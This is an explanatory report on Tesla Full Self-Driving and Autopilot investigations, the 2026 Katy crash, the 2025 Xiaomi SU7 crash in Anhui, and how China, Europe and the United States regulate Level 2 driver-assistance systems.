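NHTSA opened a second investigation on 7 October 2025, into FSD breaking traffic laws. It covered 2.9 million cars and started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) groups the reports by what the car did. Some incidents appear in more than one row.

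| What the car did | Owners' complaints | Tesla's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran or misread a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered, or tried to enter, lanes for oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Autopilot typically failed by carrying on when it should have stopped or turned. These cars instead did something new that their drivers did not expect. At least some of them stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction. NHTSA is therefore asking whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", that is, happen too suddenly for even an attentive driver to prevent them.

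If a car sets off from a red light, the driver has a short time to stop it. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches a crossing lane five metres away in 2.2 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard stops it after about three metres. A driver who is looking away and reacts a second later has already travelled six metres and is in the path of crossing traffic. A swerve towards oncoming traffic leaves the driver even less time, because a car in the middle of its lane can reach the line in about a second.

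NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December 2025, gives a total of 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media accounts. The total had been 58 eight weeks earlier, but news of an investigation prompts more owners to complain, so the rise does not show that the cars were getting worse. NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage with FSD on and off, and for its view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash, with answers due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA has published no findings, and the case appears to remain open.

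The letter also asks about railway crossings. At least six Tesla owners had reported crashes or near-collisions at crossings with FSD on, according to an NBC News investigation cited in a 2025 letter from Senator Markey's office. Several had video, some of which showed the car driving past warning signs or failing to respond to active gates. Six reports cannot establish how often this happens, but a collision with a train can kill everyone in the car.

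Railway crossings are also much easier to deal with than glare, because they don't move and maps already show them. Tesla could require the driver's confirmation before each one, or have the car slow down and hand over control well in advance. NHTSA understands that Tesla has already taken action at a junction in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the red-light incidents happened. Unlike a fix for one junction, which depends on somebody reporting a problem, a rule for all railway crossings could protect drivers in places where nothing has gone wrong yet.

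### From the steering wheel to the cabin camera

Tesla added the cabin camera to the steering-wheel check in 2021, and in 2024 it changed FSD to rely mainly on the camera. As long as the camera can see the driver's eyes, the driver no longer has to nudge the wheel regularly. If something blocks the camera's view, the car goes back to checking for torque on the steering wheel.

The camera measures something closer to attention. It could have detected the Key Largo driver bending down for his phone, and using it removes the prompts that led drivers to nudge the wheel without thinking. But a driver with hands in their lap takes longer to correct the steering. A camera system can also classify a driver as attentive when she is looking at a phone, as Ford's did.

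Tesla has since relaxed the check on phones. EVMagz reported that, around the time of NHTSA's December 2025 letter, Elon Musk said the latest version of FSD allowed texting in some driving situations. Almost every American state bans texting while driving, and someone using a Level 2 system is legally driving. NHTSA's reports include cars that stopped at a red light and then drove through it, so texting is risky even at a red light, where many people would consider it safest. The driver in the example above had about half a second to spare, less than most people need to read a message.

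Tesla could argue that drivers text anyway, and that those who switch FSD off to avoid warnings are in more danger than those who leave it on. That may be true of some drivers, but Tesla would need to show that they outnumber the drivers who text more because the car no longer warns them. In its letter, NHTSA asks how the system keeps drivers attentive and whether it adjusts its checks to the surroundings, so Tesla may have supplied some of that evidence.

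### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 at 8:03 p.m., a 2025 Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a brick house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The street has a 30 mph speed limit and ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right, but the car went straight on. It was daylight and the road was dry.

The driver, a 44-year-old man, told the police that he was using FSD. Early coverage focused on his statement, while the system's role was still unclear. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, said three days later that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, the car had reached 73 mph, and he had kept the pedal down even after the impact.

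Federal investigators' first findings support the main part of Tesla's account. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report published on 15 July, states that the driver engaged FSD, then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed. At 73 mph, it had about six times the kinetic energy it would have had at the speed limit.

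Why he pressed the pedal is much less clear. According to an arrest affidavit described by the Reuters reporters Stempel and Novak Jones, he said that he was making a food delivery, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". He had not used the brake in the last minute. Electrek reported that he held the accelerator down for about six seconds and that investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or floor mat interference. Medical tests found no alcohol, drugs, seizure, stroke or heart attack, but they do not rule out that he fainted or fell asleep.

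Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash* reports that the police also found searches on his phone such as "tesla fsd too timid". These suggest that he sometimes wanted the car to go faster, which would give him a reason to press the accelerator but little reason to floor it towards a house. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and the woman's family sued him and Tesla.

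Fortune (2026) reported that the NTSB's findings suggested the software was not to blame. That is a reasonable conclusion about the car's speed, since the driver was pressing the accelerator, but it goes further than the NTSB, which has not yet determined a probable cause. The public still does not know what the cabin camera recorded, whether the car warned him, or whether it could have cut the power when it detected the end of the road. If he was unconscious, a camera that monitors the driver's eyes might have noticed.

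The Katy crash resembles the one at Key Largo, where a driver also overrode the car's speed and went straight through a T-junction. Tesla had advised against using Autopilot on the Key Largo road, but FSD is meant for streets like the one in Katy. Limiting the system to roads Tesla considers suitable would therefore have made no difference. The design question is how much speed the car should let a driver add while supervising the system. Drivers sometimes need to accelerate suddenly to get out of danger, but few need to go 40 mph over the limit on a residential street for several seconds.

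### Evidence in Tesla's favour

In May 2026 NHTSA said that recent Model Ys were the first cars to pass its new benchmark for driver-assistance systems. The tests, which the agency decided in 2024 to add to its car ratings, cover emergency braking for pedestrians, lane-keeping assist, and blind-spot warning and intervention. These features act briefly while a person drives. Passing is good evidence that a Tesla without radar can detect nearby people and vehicles under test conditions, but it is little evidence about FSD, because the tests do not measure how a car handles a whole journey or how well its driver supervises. Being first also depends partly on which cars NHTSA tested first.

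Tesla claims more broadly that FSD is far safer than human driving. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 that the analysis behind this claim was weak and misleading. Markey is a long-standing critic of Tesla, but some of his objection follows from what Tesla told NHTSA. If the company could not consistently identify crashes that happened with FSD on, its crash rates for that period are uncertain too. These rates also need the adjustments for road type and crash severity that Goodall applied to Autopilot's figures.

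Even an accurate crash rate would measure the software and the driver together. Suppose FSD would crash once every 50,000 miles if nobody intervened, and drivers prevent 99 of every 100 such crashes. The published figure would be one crash every five million miles. That would be an excellent record for a supervised system, but it would not justify letting drivers look at their phones, because drivers would be preventing nearly all the crashes. A low crash rate therefore supports FSD as people now use it, but is weak evidence that relaxing the warnings would be safe.

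The public cannot check much of this. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more deaths in crashes where Tesla's filings listed one of the two systems as engaged. Because the federal records are redacted, researchers can't tell whether these crashes involved the product Tesla is still developing or the one it has withdrawn.

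### The names, and the end of Autopilot

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It argued that the names and advertisements suggested a car that could drive itself, which no Tesla on sale could do. Tesla responded that it had always told customers to supervise.

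An administrative judge heard the case in 2025 and found that both names were misleading. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. In December 2025 the department accepted the finding but put the manufacturing suspension on hold, and gave Tesla time to stop using "Autopilot" before any suspension of sales. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward with a problem. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had made the required changes and would not lose its licence.

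Tesla had by then dropped Autopilot as a product. Its new cars come with adaptive cruise control, but buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to FSD, which Tesla stopped offering as a one-time purchase in February 2026. Marquette Law School links Tesla's dropping of the name to the Key Largo verdict of August 2025. The California deadline was closer in time to the decision, and Tesla also had a commercial reason, since lane centring once came with the car and drivers now have to pay a subscription for it.

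"Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is more accurate than the old name because it mentions the driver's role, though "Full Self-Driving" and "Supervised" contradict each other. Musk acknowledged in April 2026 that cars with Tesla's third-generation computer will never drive unsupervised without new hardware, although the company had promised buyers that they would. The name "Autopilot" has also stayed in use after the product ended, and the driver in Katy told paramedics that his car was on "Autopilot".

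Withdrawing Autosteer from new cars prevents its use on unsuitable roads more completely than a map limit would. But a buyer who wants lane centring only for motorways now has to subscribe to a system that also drives through towns. The change does not affect existing cars, so most of the two million Teslas in the 2023 recall can still use Autosteer on highways with crossing traffic, although Tesla designed it for roads without such traffic.

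## The 2025 Xiaomi crash and the rules in China, Europe and the United States

No American rule requires carmakers to restrict a Level 2 system to the roads it was designed for. China has adopted such a rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the United Nations regulations that European countries apply fall between the two. Chinese officials began work on their rule in early 2024. The subject became a national controversy in March 2025, when three young women died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been steering itself along an expressway.

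### Two to four seconds

Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, launched the SU7 electric saloon in 2024. On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7 was travelling through Anhui province with Navigate on Autopilot (NOA) switched on. Chinese carmakers use this term for Level 2 systems that follow a navigation route, change lanes and take motorway ramps. The system in the SU7 is not a Tesla product. Roadworks had closed the car's lane, and barriers diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway.

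Xiaomi published a timeline three days later, which Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA is on, at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | It warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | It warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
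| 22:44:26 | She turns the wheel one degree right and presses the pedal 38% of the way |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier; its last recorded speed is about 97 km/h |

The driver therefore had between two and four seconds after the warning. If the SU7 slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, it travelled about 59 metres in two seconds or 118 metres in four. A Chinese newspaper report, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), puts the distance at about 64 metres, which is how far the car would travel in two seconds at a constant 116 km/h.

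The driver took over within about a second, faster than the 1.5 seconds assumed for the earlier crashes. If she had then braked at 0.7 g, she would have needed about 108 metres in all to stop. With four seconds she could have stopped just short of the barrier, but with two she would still have hit it at around 90 km/h. Two seconds fits the data better, because braking for three seconds with the pedal a third of the way down would probably have slowed the car by more than 19 km/h.

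Xiaomi advertised a stopping distance of 35.5 metres from 100 km/h, which corresponds to about 48 metres from 116 km/h. If the car had braked fully when it gave the warning, it might have stopped in time, or nearly so. But Yan Caijing (2025) reported that Xiaomi's emergency braking, which worked between 8 and 135 km/h, responded only to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, not to cones or water-filled barriers.

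The cheapest SU7, the version in this crash, also had no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and detects stationary objects well. An industry insider quoted in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* said that systems of this type can detect objects about 100 metres away on a motorway but become much less reliable beyond 60 metres. With 60 metres' notice, a driver with the usual reaction time can stop in time only at speeds up to about 73 km/h, and Xiaomi let the system run much faster.

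All of this depends on Xiaomi's data. Zhang Xiang, who heads the secretariat of an industry association, complained to Yan Caijing that carmakers act as both player and referee after such crashes. The timeline doesn't show where the driver was looking before the warning, or whether she had noticed signs for the roadworks. But she had received no alert for more than seven minutes and reacted quickly to the last one, so there is less reason to blame inattention than in the Mountain View or Key Largo crashes.

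### Were roadworks inside the system's domain?

The expressway was clearly a suitable type of road for NOA, but Xiaomi had given drivers two different messages about roadworks. At the car's launch, it advertised that highway NOA could do "construction avoidance", according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025). China Newsweek (2025) reported that the manual listed roadworks, cones and barriers among the situations in which the driver must brake in good time and take over if necessary.

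As described, the manual did not exclude roadworks from the domain. NOA could keep running through them, and the driver was responsible for the hazard. This is a common way to write a limit for a Level 2 system, but it is hard to follow when the car detects a barrier only two seconds away. Zhang Kangkang, an automotive researcher at Tsinghua University, told Southern Metropolis Daily that two seconds might not be enough time to take over. He added that takeover time has no legal significance at Level 2 because the driver is supposed to supervise throughout.

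Within about a week of the crash, electronic signs on expressways in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang showed messages such as "Roadworks ahead, turn off driver assistance". A car safety researcher told China Newsweek that no car on the market could read such signs. An engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling said that digital maps already marked roadworks and that carmakers would eventually add this information to their systems. A map warning one kilometre before the barrier would have given the SU7's driver 31 seconds to react.

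### Advertising, software updates and a recall

China had started to tighten its rules before the crash. Since 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation has required carmakers that repair defects with software to register their plans and treat the repair as a recall, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Recalls 117000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver Assistance Safety Risks* (2025). In February 2025 regulators warned carmakers not to use over-the-air updates to conceal defects or evade liability. These updates can change how a car steers overnight, and without a registered recall the public may never learn of the defect.

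After the crash, employees at several carmakers described new advertising restrictions, which they called the strictest yet, that would ban terms such as "valet parking" and "one-tap summon". In September 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft standard stating that Level 2 systems are not autonomous driving. One aim was to curb slogans such as "zero takeover" (Li, 2025, *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*).

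Two days after the ministry published the draft, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 standard SU7s for a free software update. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator found defects in how NOA recognised, warned of and handled certain extreme situations. The regulator treated the system's own performance as defective, even though the driver was legally responsible for supervising it. This went further than Tesla's 2023 American recall, in which the company described the defect only as insufficient controls on the driver.

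### What the Chinese standard requires

The ministry announced the new mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, on 2 July 2026, according to gov.cn's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). By then, 70% of new passenger cars in China came with combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2. More than 30% of new models had NOA, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

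The April 2026 approval draft would give new models 13 months from the standard's start date to meet every requirement, and already approved models 25 months, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. If the final version kept those periods, they end in February 2028 and February 2029.

The most detailed account of the requirements is the September 2025 consultation draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025). The ministry may have changed individual figures since. The draft divides roads into two classes. Class A consists of expressways, including urban ones, and Class B is everything else. It then sets different limits for three kinds of system:

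- **Basic single-lane systems** keep the car in one lane and may run only on Class A roads.
- **Basic multi-lane systems** also change lanes when the driver starts the manoeuvre, again only on Class A roads.
- **Navigation-assisted systems**, such as NOA, may run on either class. On Class B roads they must at least be able to drive straight through junctions and respond to traffic lights and stop lines.

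This addresses the mismatch that made Autosteer dangerous in Florida. A maker must either block simple lane centring on roads with junctions or build a system that can handle those roads.

Under the draft, the car must not activate a navigation-assisted system if it detects that it is outside the operational design domain. While the system is on, the car should keep checking for the boundary of that domain and alert the driver before crossing it. If the car detects that it has crossed the boundary, it must warn the driver to take control at once and end its assistance in a controllable way. The draft also requires makers to design for foreseeable misuse.

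A system "shall aim" to check continuously for the boundary, which is a weaker requirement than "shall". According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's drafting notes, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), makers should normally meet a "shall aim" requirement, but outside conditions may sometimes prevent it.

Makers must also list the boundaries their cars can't detect and explain why the system stays safe anyway. In the notes' example of heavy dust, a car may be unable to measure visibility, but it can detect that its sensors are blocked or that only a short stretch of lane line is visible, and keep the system from activating.

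The draft would require the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes above 10 km/h. It also sets the longest delay permitted at each step.

| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | After 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can tell that the driver is watching the road | After 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning | 10 seconds later | 3 seconds later |
| Warning to take control immediately | Not specified | 5 seconds later |
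| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 10 seconds later | 10 seconds later |
| Longest total | 30 seconds | 23 seconds |

Drivers therefore cannot drive hands-free for long stretches. Systems that can propose or start a lane change themselves must be able to change lanes on an expressway during this final stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. This requirement addresses NTSB member Christopher Hart's objection after the Williston crash that a Tesla with an unresponsive driver would stop in a live traffic lane.

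After an emergency stop of this kind, or repeated lapses, the car must lock the driver out of the system for a period, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). The draft also requires drivers to complete training before the system will start, and the car must check whether the person driving has done so. The woman driving the SU7 was not its registered owner, so training only the owner would not have reached her.

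Approval combines track tests, road tests and a review of the maker's safety documents. In one track test, the car approaches roadworks and must avoid hitting the barriers or anything else by changing lanes or braking, including emergency braking. Testers run most scenarios at the highest speed the driver can set, so a maker can't pass at 60 km/h and then sell a system that runs at 120 km/h. A standard SU7 that behaved as it did in Anhui would presumably have failed the roadworks test.

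Testers need to run each track test only once, so a system that hits the barrier on one approach in ten would have a 90% chance of passing. The road test lasts 72 hours for each class of road, or about 7,200 km at an average of 100 km/h. That can reveal frequent mistakes but is very unlikely to reveal failures that happen once in a million kilometres. Catching those depends heavily on how critically the examiners read the maker's documents. Xiaomi and Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary were among the companies that helped to draft the standard.

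### Europe: approval first, with hands on the wheel

European countries also require approval before sale. A national authority checks a type of car against UN regulations, and other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the approval.

Regulation 79, on steering, governed lane centring for years and is the source of the 15-second hands-off warning that the NTSB cited after Williston. When a car reaches the limit of its steering ability in a bend and starts to leave its lane, the regulation requires it to keep helping as far as it can and to warn the driver. The regulation does not confine lane centring to motorways, but before a lane change that the driver starts with the indicator, the car must check that pedestrians and cyclists are banned from the road and that opposing traffic is physically separated. European regulators were therefore already restricting where one Level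 2 function could operate while Tesla was telling the NTSB that such limits did not apply at that level.

A broader rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), came into force on 22 September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems", the UN's term for Level 2. It adds checks on where the driver is looking and requires makers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. If the car detects that it has passed a system boundary, it must tell the driver and end its assistance in a controllable way. The Chinese drafters worked through this regulation clause by clause and took much of their own text from it.

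Europe has been loosening the limits on what these systems may do. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not on other roads, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) by the ETSC, a road safety organisation in Brussels. The ETSC called the technology risky. Ford makes a similar distinction between hands-free and hands-on roads.

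The rules on boundaries are still changing too. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a March 2026 draft that defines a "highway-like road" and revises what a car must do at its boundaries. In May the British government proposed further wording on detecting boundaries and steering support at them, but a later text replaced it.

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law lets a country provisionally approve technology that existing rules don't allow. Ford used it to offer hands-free BlueCruise on European motorways. Tesla said in 2025 that it was seeking approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) through the Dutch vehicle authority. It planned to rely on Regulation 171 where its system complied and on Article 39 exemptions for the rest, including Level 2 driving off motorways. This process requires Tesla to get approval before customers use the system, whereas in the United States it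 released the system first and answered NHTSA's questions afterwards.

### The United States: reports and recalls

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. No federal standard is specific to Level 2 systems. The forthcoming emergency braking rule will improve one safeguard but will not limit where a car may steer itself. If a feature proves dangerous, NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall, as it did with Autopilot.

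This approach depends on NHTSA finding out about crashes, which it does mainly through its Standing General Order of 2021. For Level 2 systems, the order covers crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, if the system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

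NHTSA relaxed the order, effective 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to file the most urgent reports (Mayer Brown, 2025), and they no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). Neither change is a serious loss, because four extra days hardly matter in an investigation that takes years, and duplicate reports make the data harder to use.

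The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. A Department of Transportation filing from May 2026 still describes the order as in effect. A permanent rule would preserve the agency's crash information, but it would not require any car to stay within its operational design domain. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 for a way to verify such limits, and NHTSA has not developed one.

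### Who has to stop the feature?

| | China, under the new standard | Europe, under UN regulations | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Track tests, road tests and documents | Approval by a national authority | The maker certifies its own car |
| Simple lane centring on a road with junctions | The car must block it | Allowed, with hands on the wheel | Allowed |
| Car detects that it has left its domain | It must warn the driver and end assistance safely | It must warn the driver and end assistance safely | The maker decides |
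| Car cannot detect the boundary | The driver must act, and the maker must justify the design in advance | The driver must act | The driver must act |

The three sets of rules would treat a car like the one at Williston differently if it were using simple lane centring on a divided highway with driveways. In China, the maker would have to prevent the driver from switching lane centring on there. In Europe, the driver could use it but would soon get a warning to hold the wheel. In the United States, the driver would decide whether to use it, unless the maker had chosen to add a limit.

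Even in China, where the standard requires the domain to be enforced, the driver still has to supervise, and the car has to act only on boundaries it can detect. The maker is responsible for the predictable limits, mainly the type of road, and the driver is responsible for much of the rest.

### Arguments over mandatory enforcement

Competition is a good reason to make enforcement compulsory. A carmaker that blocks a feature on some roads makes its car look less capable than a rival's, and a rule that binds every carmaker removes that disadvantage. The pressure is especially strong in China, where KrASIA reported that highway navigation had reached cars costing less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

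A rule can also take effect before people die, whereas NHTSA needed years of crash reports to obtain the 2023 Autopilot recall. Cars with navigation already carry the map needed to check the type of road, so the check adds little expense.

Opponents can point out that the Xiaomi crash happened on an approved type of road, so a road-type limit would not have prevented it. The car would have needed up-to-date information about the roadworks, and road crews can move a barrier before most maps show the change. The roadworks test is more useful than the road classes for hazards like this, because it requires the system to cope with the hazard instead of trying to avoid it.

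Enforcement can also create a danger, because a car that stops steering the moment it detects a design limit may surprise the driver, as happened when Autosteer was accidentally switched off. Both the Chinese draft and Regulation 171 therefore require assistance to end in a way the driver can control. This works well at the end of a motorway, which the car can predict a kilometre ahead, but badly in a sudden cloudburst, when the car may detect the limit only after its cameras have begun to fail.

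A maker might also respond by declaring a wider domain. Since it writes the definition, it could avoid blocking a feature on country roads by stating that the feature is suitable for them. China's draft makes this harder by setting tests and required abilities for Class B roads. A rule that only required makers to enforce their chosen domain would reward vague or generous definitions.

The hardest objection to assess is that limits on lane centring take away a safety benefit. Lane centring might keep a tired driver from drifting off a rural road with no barrier, where a drift can be fatal. No study has measured that benefit separately for such roads, or the harm from crossing traffic on them. Lane-keeping assist, which the Chinese draft requires on every car with a navigation-assisted system, could provide part of the benefit while leaving the driver to steer. That reduces what is lost by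 blocking continuous steering, although lane-keeping assist was unreliable in the North Carolina tests.
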